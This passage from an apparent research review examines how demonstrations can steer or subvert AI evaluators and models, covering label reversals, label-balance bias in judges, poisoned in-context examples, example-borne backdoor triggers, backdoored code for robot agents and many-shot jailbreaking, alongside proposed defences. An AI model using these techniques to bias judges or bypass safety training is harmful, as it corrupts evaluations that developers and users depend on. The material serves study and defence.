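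Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, compress a user's choices into a short numerical description and use it to score responses. When they reversed 25% of the choices at test time, the model still beat reward models that ignore the individual user, and longer histories made it more accurate at the same level of noise. With 50% reversed, the choices carried no information and the model did no better than those reward models. The results suggest that the method can tolerate careless users, but they are weaker evidence about attackers, who would choose which labels to reverse and would reverse more than half. Since randomly reversing half the labels erases a user's preferences, reversing more than half would presumably begin to describe a user with the opposite preferences.

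A clever choice of labels could do more with fewer. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, studied which choices reveal a user's standard. Imagine that half of all users always pick the more helpful response and the other half always pick the more honest one. A choice is informative only if the more helpful response is the less honest one, because otherwise both kinds of user would choose the same way. They derived the error rate of the best possible guess about a user after seeing one choice:

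error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty among the responses. If the two are perfectly opposed (ρ = −1), the error is zero, so one choice is enough. The error is 25% if they are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 50%, the same as guessing at random, if they always go together (ρ = 1).

Suppose a user has made eight choices, and in six of them all users would have chosen the same response. Only the other two show what kind of user this is. Reversing those two labels changes 25% of the set, the same share as reversing two at random, but it could make the model follow the wrong kind of user's preferences whenever users disagree. Kobalczyk and colleagues' model averages its encoded examples, so each has a weight of one eighth. This doesn't limit an example's influence, because the encodings can vary in size. The researchers did not test altered labels, so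 the size of this effect is unknown.

The timing of misleading feedback can also matter. *T-POP* (2025) describes a system that personalises a model's answers as a user compares pairs of answers over many rounds. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the feedback, the result depended most on consistency in the early and middle rounds. An attacker who briefly has access to a new account might therefore do more harm than one who arrives later.

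Wang and colleagues provide the closest parallel to ICRM. Having found that their reward models made little use of labels, they first tried adding an instruction to pay attention to them. On one dataset the share of predictions that changed after a reversal rose from 7% to 9%, and on another it fell from 21% to 8%. They then designed a different kind of model, P-TTT, which turns the examples into a temporary change to a few of its weights. For each example, it makes this update:

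new W = old W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

W is a matrix of weights, η is a step size, and v is a direction associated with high scores. The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the update. Wang and colleagues prove that in a simplified one-layer model, reversing every label exactly negates the examples' effect on the score gap. If response A leads by 0.2 without examples and by 1.4 with them, the effect is 1.2. Reversing every label changes the effect to −1.2, so A trails by 1.0.

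In experiments with four examples and models of at most about a billion parameters, reversing the example labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14% for the models that read examples in their input. P-TTT was also the better reward model. On a dataset with two kinds of simulated user, its Qwen version predicted 75.4% of preferences correctly, compared with 53.3% for the older version, which read its examples. The older version's resistance to reversed labels was of little value because its predictions were barely better than chance.

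Wang and colleagues tested only label reversals that described a coherent user with the opposite preference, so when P-TTT changed its prediction, the new prediction was correct for that user. If an attacker had reversed the same labels in another user's history, the same change would have been a successful attack.

### The argument that steerability entails vulnerability

That ambiguity leads to a general argument, with three premises:

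1. A steerable evaluator's verdicts depend on its demonstrations.
2. Some honest people want unusual standards.
3. The text of a demonstration does not prove who supplied it, or why.

An attacker who sells a terse chatbot could take the ten examples from the reader who favours one-line answers and put them, word for word, into an evaluator that a whole company relies on. The function J(x, y | C) would receive the same inputs in both cases, so it would give the same verdicts, or the same probabilities if the evaluator has a random element. It therefore cannot follow the reader's examples while ignoring the attacker's. A more capable model would have the same problem, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two people.

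The argument covers only verdicts that some honest person could also have asked a steerable evaluator for. It doesn't establish how many examples the attacker needs. The attack is harmful only when the verdicts affect someone other than the person who supplied the examples. The argument doesn't cover hidden triggers, because an honest person would have no reason to supply one, and a check could in principle tell the attacker's examples from an honest person's.

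Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a formal version for AI assistants with long-term memory. Their assistant reads that a user's preference has changed and has to decide whether the change is genuine or planted. For any rule that looks only at when the old preference was last confirmed and which channel the new text came through, they show that a capable attacker can ensure:

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − δ

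Both errors are rates between 0 and 1. δ measures how well the information available to the rule separates genuine changes from the attacker's best imitation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It is 0 when the attacker can imitate genuine changes word for word. If δ is 0.3 and the rule wrongly rejects 10% of genuine changes, it must accept at least 60% of planted ones. The proof concerns memory rather than demonstrations, but it rests on a standard result about telling two distributions apart, which would also apply to a rule that reads demonstrations.

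Since the conclusion follows from the premises, a defence has to make one of them false, at least in part.

**Capping the influence of examples.** Reward models can depend on demonstrations to different degrees. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that even the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy on individual users' preferences in every domain, so many current evaluators are not very steerable. A developer could also limit steerability deliberately. Suppose the examples can move a score gap by at most 1. A response that leads by 2 without examples would still lead by 1 in the worst case, and its chance of winning would fall from 88% to 73%. A response that leads by 0.5 could lose. Examples could therefore reverse only close verdicts, which may be what a developer wants if most honest differences of taste concern close calls. But the cap would also stop an honest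 user from reversing a clear verdict. None of the reward models described here has such a cap.

Developers could instead cap the influence of each example, for instance by voting over groups of examples. This helps when an attacker controls two of eight demonstrations, but not when the attacker supplies all eight, as in the argument.

**Setting limits that no example can override.** Hardly any honest users, even those with unusual standards, want a judge that prefers dangerous medical advice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer ICRM to prefer harmful behaviour. They recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse, and adding safety rules that apply whatever the examples show. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), an early case for AI systems that serve people with different values, likewise favours steering within an acceptable range,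 and notes that someone has to decide which attributes that range includes.

CAPTURE contains such a limit. A separate classifier, which never reads the assistant's memory, rates the risk of each possible reply, and the system discards every reply rated above a fixed threshold. In cases where a user's preferences conflicted with safety, attacks still succeeded 8% of the time with the limit in place, and three times as often when Hossain and colleagues removed it. However, the limit also reduced the share of genuine preference changes that the assistant followed by four percentage points.

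A limit like this makes the second premise false only for the worst outcomes. In the pharmacy example, a fixed rule could block any draft that names a dangerous dose. The rule couldn't settle whether the judge should accept drafts that name a correct dose, because one pharmacy may forbid them and another may want them. An attacker who wants more favourable scores for a brand, shorter answers or a lower pass mark is asking for something honest customers also request. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), which covers a model with an adjustable balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, calls the choice of which trade-offs to expose a governance question. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), on another reward model that learns from a few examples, warns of malicious use and leaves prevention to further research.

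The third premise is true of text, but a system can also authenticate who supplied the text. If the server records who submitted each demonstration, the reader's ten examples and the attacker's ten are no longer identical inputs. The evaluator could then apply the reader's examples to the reader's own requests and refuse to use the attacker's examples for the company. Unlike a cap or a fixed limit, this doesn't narrow the range of standards an honest user can set.

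Filtering changes by source is only as reliable as the record of who wrote them. Hossain and colleagues tested a simple filter that accepted changes from the user's own channel and rejected all others. When attackers planted text in outside documents, 4.8% of attacks succeeded. When the user had pasted a passage from such a document into the conversation, the filter attributed the attacker's words to the user, and 43.6% succeeded. CAPTURE also uses the history of the user's preferences, and 17.5% of the pasted attacks got past it. This rate rose to 38.1% when the attacker searched for wordings that the released model would accept.

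Sometimes the authenticated person is the attacker. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) examines users who plant false background about themselves in an assistant's memory so that a later harmful request looks innocent. Such attacks succeeded in 18% to 25% of cases on average, compared with 4% when the assistant had no memory. A correct record of who wrote the text would not have stopped these attacks. The equivalent for an evaluator is an authorized staff member who adds hostile demonstrations.

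A system can also ask the user when it is unsure whether a change is genuine, as CAPTURE does. Hossain and colleagues prove that this beats any rule that never asks, provided the penalty for asking and the chance of a wrong answer are jointly small enough. The bound on rules that use only existing information no longer applies, because the user's reply adds new information. In the pharmacy example, the developer would ask the head pharmacist whether drafts that name a dose should now pass. This is harder with a model like ICRM, which turns demonstrations into scores without stating a rule. The developer would have to show the pharmacist the verdicts that had changed and ask whether they were right.

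## How prompted judges respond to their examples

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM to follow its demonstrations, but most judges have had no such training and already apply some standard of what makes an answer good or safe. Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how well a prompt can change that standard. In one, a judge that saw mostly accepted examples approved 86% of a set of answers, while people approved 56.5%. In the other, 13 judges mostly kept applying their own standard of safety when the prompt defined safety differently. Neither study included an attacker, and only the first changed the judge's examples.

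### Three accepts and one reject

The first study, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the proportion of accepts and rejects (the label balance) in a judge's examples. A video model answered questions about short clips, and the judge, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with the correct one without seeing the clip. Its verdict was either "Yes" or "No", whichever scored higher.

The team drew sets of four examples from the training questions of NExT-QA, a benchmark whose answers are often phrases, and used the same sets on MSVD-QA, whose answers are mostly single words. The judge assessed the same 200 answers per dataset with each set, so any difference in its verdicts had to come from the examples. Two people labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the roughly 15% on which they disagreed.

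| Dataset | Accepts among the four examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
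| MSVD-QA | 2 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

When its examples included three accepts, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people had rejected, compared with 40 and 33 for the two balanced sets. Including three rejects had almost no effect, though on NExT-QA the judge was slightly more lenient with three rejects than with balanced examples.

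The judge did not become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On NExT-QA it made 73 errors with three accepts, compared with 82 and 69 with the balanced sets, because the extra false accepts came with fewer false rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to tell things apart from their readiness to say yes, expresses this in two numbers:

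discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A high d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones well, and a low c means it is lenient.

With three accepts on NExT-QA, H was 106/113 and F was 66/87, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −1.12. For the other three sets, d′ ranges from 0.43 to 0.93 and c from −0.16 to −0.08. The judge's discrimination therefore stayed within its usual range, while its threshold fell by about one standard deviation. The pattern was the same on MSVD-QA, where c fell from about −0.3 to −0.9. Each d′ is uncertain by about 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a small change in discrimination.

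An attacker might therefore be able to inflate all scores using only correctly labeled examples, by including more accepts than rejects. Replacing a balanced set with an accept-heavy one raised the acceptance rate by about 31 percentage points on NExT-QA and 19 on MSVD-QA. A developer could inflate scores the same way by accident, since people tend to choose good answers as examples.

### Why the effect went one way

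The team's explanation starts from the judge's prior, its tendency to answer "Yes" before it considers a particular answer. In symbols, the judge accepts when

m + b > 0

where m is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score for that answer, and b is the shift that the examples cause. The team proposes that this judge already leans towards "Yes". Accept-heavy examples add to the lean, while reject-heavy examples first have to cancel it.

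The counts give this explanation little support. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. On MSVD-QA, it accepted slightly fewer than people with one balanced set and slightly more with the other. A bias this small could not hide a large drop in acceptance. If the reject-heavy set had raised the judge's threshold for accepting answers as much as the accept-heavy set lowered it, the judge would have accepted only about 20% of the NExT-QA answers, assuming its scores follow normal curves, rather than the 58% it did accept.

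Three rejects may cause a much smaller shift than three accepts. Alternatively, many answers may score just below the threshold and few just above it, so a small upward shift would change many more verdicts than a small downward one. The scores for "Yes" and "No" would distinguish these possibilities, but the team did not record them and presents its mechanism as an interpretation.

The main result also depends on one accept-heavy set. No other set contains its four examples. It has one question about causes, two about the order of events and one descriptive question, while the other sets each have two about causes, one about order and one descriptive. The team argues that question type matters little because the judge's scores differ by only about nine points between types. But that comparison is between types of question being judged, and it doesn't show how the types used in the examples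 affect the judge.

Results from prompts with a single example offer some support. When the example was an accept, scores were 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than when it was a reject. However, these scores come from the full test sets, where the video model also received the examples, which may have changed its answers. The differences are also smaller than the variation between random draws of examples. The team tested only one small judge, with yes-or-no verdicts.

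Examples can also make judges stricter. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 26 judges that decide whether an edit to a chart followed the user's instruction and left everything else unchanged. On average, the judges accepted 82% of good edits but rejected only 42% of bad ones. With four examples, Gemini-3-Pro rejected 84.3% of bad edits, up from 64.0%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 82.5%, up from 69.6%. For three weaker judges, the change in this rejection rate ranged from −0.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

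Wu and colleagues did not report how many of the four examples were accepts or what happened to good edits. The two strong judges may have learned to spot more errors, or they may have rejected more of everything. In either case, they accepted fewer bad charts when given examples, despite their lean towards acceptance. The claim that examples can only inflate a judge's scores therefore probably doesn't hold for all judges.

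### Earlier work on label balance

Before anyone looked for the effect of label balance in judges, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that the language model GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among its examples, a tendency now known as majority-label bias. GPT-3 also favoured the label of the last example and labels that are common words. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) grouped these effects with other undesirable preferences for particular label names. Models show some of these preferences even without examples. When Song and colleagues asked several models to pick a random number from 1 to 10, different models favoured different numbers, which matters for a judge that gives marks out of ten.

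Later models seemed more resistant. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested models on many tasks and found little increase in bias unless one label had a single example or none. Both the accept-heavy and reject-heavy sets in the video experiment meet that condition, since each has only one example of the less common label, but the reject-heavy set hardly changed the verdicts.

Larger commercial models responded more evenly in another study. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example images with diagnoses and asked them to diagnose new ones. As the share of positive examples rose, the share of positive diagnoses rose too, mostly in a nearly straight line. If judges responded the same way, an attacker could change the label balance to make them stricter as well as more lenient. The task was medical classification, so it is uncertain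 whether this pattern would carry over to accept-or-reject verdicts on text.

Xu and colleagues also varied how often the diagnosis was positive within each demographic group, keeping the number of examples constant. The models picked up these group-specific rates, which is relevant to an attacker who wants to change verdicts on only one subject. The average prediction differed by up to 30 percentage points between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients for skin lesions, and by up to about 10 between men and women for chest X-rays. The effect may have been larger for skin lesions because the models could identify skin tone much more reliably than sex.

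A supplement maker whose brand name appears only in the pharmacy's accepted examples might exploit the same tendency, even if the set had as many rejects as accepts. No study has tested this on a judge.

### Whether the labels have to be correct

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in a model's examples with random ones barely reduced its accuracy. This suggested that models use examples mainly to learn the format of the task and the possible answers. If so, an attacker who kept the label balance the same would gain little from false verdicts.

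Random labels are a weak test, however, because they follow no rule that a model could learn. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with consistently reversed labels, so that every positive film review in the examples was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family as the video judge, classified 90.4% of reviews correctly. Its accuracy rose to 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and fell to 47.4% with eight reversed ones.

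A model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would have scored close to zero. This one scored at about chance level, so the examples disrupted its judgment without teaching it the reversed rule. Krishna Kumar also reports that models "overrode" the meaning of the labels in 0% of cases, but no other result was possible, because a prediction counted as an override only if it matched both the true label and its reverse, which cannot happen with only two labels.

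The effect depended on the number of reversed examples and on the task. One reversed example lowered accuracy on film reviews by only 5 to 10 points. On hate speech classification, which is closer to what a safety judge does, eight reversed examples lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 53.7%. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that very large models could follow reversed labels while smaller ones could not. The much smaller ICRM followed reversed preferences in most of its verdicts, so training can evidently make up for size.

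These were ordinary classification tasks. If small judges behave similarly, an attacker who reverses all the examples is more likely to make the verdicts unreliable than to control them precisely. That could be enough for someone who only wants to get bad drafts past a filter, because a filter that decides at random lets half of them through.

### Safety judges that keep their own standard

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned in training. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specifically to detect unsafe text. One dataset contained 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators had recorded the subject and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict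 under any definition.

The standard definition allowed neutral information about subjects such as self-harm and sex but prohibited harmful content. One variant of this definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. A second classed every mention of a listed subject as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services. On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under these variants, although more than 15% should have changed. Removing the definition changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The judges were apparently applying the standard they learned in training, which happened to match the definition in the prompt.

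The judges could follow an unfamiliar definition in other circumstances. When the prompt defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Most of them also applied this definition to the multilingual requests, labelling dangerous ones safe because they did not mention ball sports. The exceptions included the Claude models, which got at least 15% of these requests wrong by this definition.

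The wording of the verdict made a difference too. Alloula and colleagues removed every reference to safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories "1" and "2", using the same criteria. The share of verdicts that changed under the variants more than doubled. Their measure counts every change, whether or not it is correct:

steerability = number of verdicts that differ between two definitions / number of requests

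The neutral labels made the judges' verdicts easier to change, and accuracy usually rose as well. Under the first variant, it rose from 57.5% to 68.1% on the multilingual requests. But when the judges had to assess a chatbot's reply to each request, their accuracy under the second variant fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

In a separate experiment, the judges received background facts instead of new definitions. For requests with slang or news from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew most of them. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests that contained rare words. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges use new information mainly where their training has left them uncertain.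 Word rarity is a rough measure of prior knowledge, however, since a common word can acquire a new meaning.

Other judges responded much more strongly to changes in a written policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial judges assess whether an AI agent had behaved safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The two policies covered the same risks but used different thresholds, such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations".

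The choice of cases explains part of the difference between the two studies. Ambiguous cases, in which human labels differ between a strict and a lenient reading, make up about 10% of the benchmark that Weng and colleagues used but half of the sample. By those labels, about half the verdicts should have changed. The judge that changed 71% of its verdicts probably overreacted. If its test cases had the same mix, it must have changed at least 42% of its verdicts on clear cases.

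Some judges also reacted to changes that should not have mattered. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies without altering their meaning and compared the verdicts with those from repeated runs of the original prompt:

excess flips = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by running the same prompt again

The excess reached 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four judges, moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning was the most disruptive rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no excess. Attackers who control only the demonstrations cannot rewrite a policy, but in a system like MemAlign their feedback may become a written guideline.

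### How both findings can hold

One hypothesis is that examples easily change how strict a judge is but rarely teach it a new standard when training has given it a firm one. In the formula m + b > 0, examples would change b, the shift applied to every candidate, but leave m, the judge's own assessment of the candidate, mostly unchanged.

A shift of 1 would make the judge accept a borderline answer with an m of −0.5, but a shift of −1 would not make it reject a request for self-harm support services that it rates as clearly safe, with an m of 4. This could explain why the video judge changed so many verdicts while the safety judges changed so few, even under the stricter definition. The video judge's verdicts often differed from people's, so many of its m values may have been near 0. Most of the verdicts that the safety judges should have changed were about content for which m was probably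 far from 0.

Several results are hard for the hypothesis to explain. The ball-sports definition led most judges to apply an entirely different standard, even to dangerous requests, rather than just changing how strict they were. Perhaps a judge's trained standard takes over only when it recognises the task as an ordinary safety check, and the definition about sport, like the labels "1" and "2", made the task look like something else. The reversed film reviews don't fit a simple shift either, since they nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell positive from negative. The hypothesis therefore applies, at most, when a judge with no special training in following examples is given a few correctly labelled ones.

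The two main studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Judges might resist examples even more than definitions, because an example only illustrates a rule instead of stating it. Or they might follow examples more readily, because an example shows exactly which verdict to give.

A judge may also learn surface features, rather than a standard, from the material in its prompt. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a reference answer to help them compare two responses, which raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%. But after another model rewrote the worse response to exploit the reference, including the reference lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Judges favoured responses that resembled the reference in format or wording, whatever their quality. This attack changed the responses being judged, but a judge might similarly favour responses that resemble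 its accepted examples.

If the hypothesis is right, an attacker would find it easier to make a judge lenient than to make it prefer dangerous advice to safe advice. Leniency alone can still do a lot of damage. When three of its four examples had "accept" verdicts, the video judge accepted 76% of wrong NExT-QA answers, even though it had not learned to prefer wrong answers.

### An experiment that could test the hypothesis

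A test would have to vary the label balance separately from the rule behind the labels. The pharmacy's judge could assess accurate drafts, half of which name a dose, after seeing one of three sets of eight examples. In the first two sets, the verdicts would depend only on accuracy, with four rejects in one set and six in the other. The third set would also have four rejects, but accurate drafts would be rejected whenever they name a dose. The acceptance rates below are invented to illustrate each outcome.

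| Examples | Only strictness changes: dose / no dose | The judge also learns the rule: dose / no dose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule, 4 accepts and 4 rejects | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Accuracy rule, 2 accepts and 6 rejects | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Dose rule, 4 accepts and 4 rejects | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% |

The difference in how the judge treats drafts with and without a dose would show whether it had learned the rule. The researchers would need to match the sets for length and subject, draw each kind of set several times, and record the judge's scores for both verdicts. They could then repeat the test with a rule that conflicts with safety training, such as accepting drafts that recommend a dangerous dose.

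The hypothesis predicts a large gap for the harmless dose rule and a small one for the dangerous rule. The gap for the dangerous rule should widen if the verdicts are labeled "1" and "2" instead of "ACCEPT" and "REJECT". If eight ordinary examples were enough to make the judge prefer dangerous doses, the hypothesis would be wrong, and an attacker could do much more with a few examples than make a judge lenient.

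## Poisoned and many-shot examples in tasks other than judging

Researchers have attacked the examples in a model's input many times, but mostly in tasks such as sorting film reviews or answering questions. Some attacks poison a handful of examples, while many-shot jailbreaking fills the input with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour. None of the attacks described here targeted an evaluator, though a few of the tasks resemble judging.

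### Changing a few words in each example

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, built an attack called ICLPoison, which edits the text of examples but not their labels. The attacker can edit some or all of a pool of labelled examples, from which a user later draws a few at random. The attacker doesn't know which model the user runs, how many examples the prompt will contain or how it will lay them out, so they prepare the edits on an open model of their own and hope that the effect carries over to the user's model and prompt.

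A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier research suggested that the hidden states just before the answer encode the task the model has inferred from its examples. When He and colleagues added random noise to these states in Llama2-7B, its accuracy fell, and it fell furthest when they disturbed every layer. ICLPoison tries to cause the same disturbance through the text. It looks for edits that maximise this distance:

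d = the smallest value, over all layers l, of ‖ h_l / ‖h_l‖ − h′_l / ‖h′_l‖ ‖

Here h_l and h′_l are the hidden states in layer l with the original and edited examples, respectively. Dividing each by its length puts all the layers on the same scale. Maximising the smallest distance forces the search to disturb every layer. The attacker may replace up to five words with near-synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end. To choose which words to replace, the search deletes each one in turn and measures how far the hidden states move, then tries replacements for the most influential words.

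The team tested eight models on five classification tasks, with five examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks when the attacker had altered the whole pool.

| Model and task | Original examples | Random labels | Near-synonyms | Changed characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, film reviews | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B, emotions in tweets | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
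| GPT-4, film reviews | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, emotions in tweets | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |

The team tested GPT-4 with examples they had prepared on Llama2-7B. Editing the text of the examples lowered GPT-4's average across the five tasks by 9 to 11 percentage points, depending on the kind of edit, compared with about 4 points for random labels.

Llama2-7B scored 18.5% on film reviews, well below the about 50% that guessing between two labels would give. Either the model usually chose the opposite label or it often produced text that was not a label, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these. If ICLPoison mostly causes invalid answers, it would have much less effect on a judge like the one in the video experiment, which could only answer "Yes" or "No".

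The attack is also untargeted. Its formula doesn't specify a label the attacker wants or a case they want to influence, so it can make a classifier unreliable without biasing it in anyone's favour.

An attacker who controlled only part of the pool did less damage, roughly in proportion to the share controlled. Altering 10% of the pool lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews by about 7 points, altering 20% lowered it by about 15, and altering the whole pool lowered it by 62 to 70. If 10% of the pool is altered and each prompt draws its five examples independently, 59% of prompts contain no altered example. The whole loss must then come from the other 41%, where accuracy would have fallen by about 17 points on average.

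### A trigger in correctly labelled examples

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output only when a particular trigger appears. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, showed that examples alone can create one. In their attack, ICLAttack, the attacker writes the whole demonstration set and the user only submits new cases. To make a model call film reviews negative, the attacker adds the same innocuous sentence to the end of several negative examples and keeps every label correct. If a new review ends with that sentence, the model should label it negative, even if the review is favourable.

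The team tested models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters, including the OPT and Falcon families, on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. The average success rate on the OPT models was 95.0%. Larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with OPT-66B and 86.6% with Falcon-180B. Five OPT models correctly classified 91.7% of reviews without the trigger when given the poisoned examples and 91.3% when given clean ones, so testing a model on ordinary reviews would not have revealed the attack.

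The published tables don't give the success rate for the same trigger with clean examples, which is the baseline needed to calculate the effect of the attack. The baseline is probably low for film reviews, since the models rarely made mistakes. The OPT models were only 72% to 77% accurate on offensive posts before the attack, so many of the posts counted as successes might have received the attacker's label anyway. The 100% success rates on that task therefore probably overstate the effect.

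The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's position. With OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of the examples and the new review, 36.2% when it came at the beginning, and 19.8% when its position was random. The model apparently relied on the words just before the label. This suggests that a brand name would be an unreliable trigger for the supplement maker to use in the pharmacy's examples, because customers' questions and draft replies could mention the brand anywhere. The experiment did not test brand names, but its random placements are the closest match to this case.

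In a second version of ICLAttack, the trigger is the wording of the template around the examples. The user's text then needs no trigger, but the attacker must control the template around each new case as well as the demonstrations.

### Poisoned examples for agents that write code

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a short program, with example programs in the prompt to show how. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned those examples in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*. Their attacker cannot see inside the language model but can supply the examples, provide a software function that the programs can call, and place objects where the robot works.

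The backdoor needs two triggers. A word in the user's instruction makes the language model add a call to the attacker's function. The function has an ordinary name and behaves normally until the robot's camera detects a certain object. In a simulated household, the object was a phone, and the robot threw it away.

By default, the prompt contained eight examples, half of them poisoned. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the target, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of household tasks, 83.3% of robot arm tasks, and 87% to 93% of cases in four image tasks. Between 7% and 11% of programs contained the backdoor even without the trigger word. The attack succeeded more often against Gemini on one of the image tasks, at 94.3%, but 19.0% of Gemini's programs contained the backdoor without the trigger word.

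Much of this success came from the wording of the examples. Over 20 rounds, one language model graded the results and another rewrote the examples. When the team skipped this step and used randomly chosen examples, success on one image task fell from 90.5% to 20.6%. An attacker who can only insert a few bad examples may therefore achieve much less than one who can test and revise them.

Poisoning more of the eight examples raised the success rate, but it also raised the share of programs in which the backdoor appeared without its trigger. Some honest examples help an attack on a single subject because they show the model how to behave on other subjects. An attacker who controlled all of a judge's examples might therefore still keep several honest ones.

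### Why a correct label does not make an example safe

Correct verdicts can fit a rule that nobody intended, as they did in the pharmacy's four-example prompt. He and colleagues draw on a theory in which a model infers a rule from its examples and applies that rule to the new case. For a judge, it can be written as:

P(verdict | x, C) = sum over rules r of P(verdict | x, r) × P(r | C)

Suppose the pharmacy's judge is given eight examples, four accepted and four rejected, and all eight verdicts are medically correct. The supplement maker's brand appears in every accepted draft and in no rejected one. The judge might learn to accept accurate drafts or to accept drafts that name the brand. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 90% to the accuracy rule and 10% to the brand rule.

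The brand rule predicts all eight verdicts perfectly. The accuracy rule is the real one, but the judge can't always tell whether a draft is accurate. If its own assessment matches the right verdict 70% of the time, the accuracy rule gives the eight verdicts a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. The probability of the brand rule then becomes:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058) ≈ 0.66

A better-informed judge, whose assessments match 90% of the time, would give the brand rule only 21%. In an honest set, some accepted drafts would omit the brand and some rejected ones would mention it, which would rule out the brand rule.

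The numbers are invented, and language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly. But the calculation suggests that correct labels offer the least protection when a judge is bad at assessing the cases itself, which is also when developers most want to supply examples.

ICLPoison shows that an attacker may not need a false rule, since its edits are meant to disturb the model's representation of the task. It chose near-synonyms by searching for words with similar embeddings, but opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings too, so some edited reviews may no longer have matched their labels. Such mismatches can't explain all the damage, because changing characters or adding tokens was almost as harmful. Filters can catch some of those character and token edits, however.

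### Hundreds of examples

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long imaginary conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

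The improvement followed a power law:

average loss = C × n^(−α) + K

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer, so a lower loss means a more successful attack. n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added, and K is the level below which the loss cannot fall.

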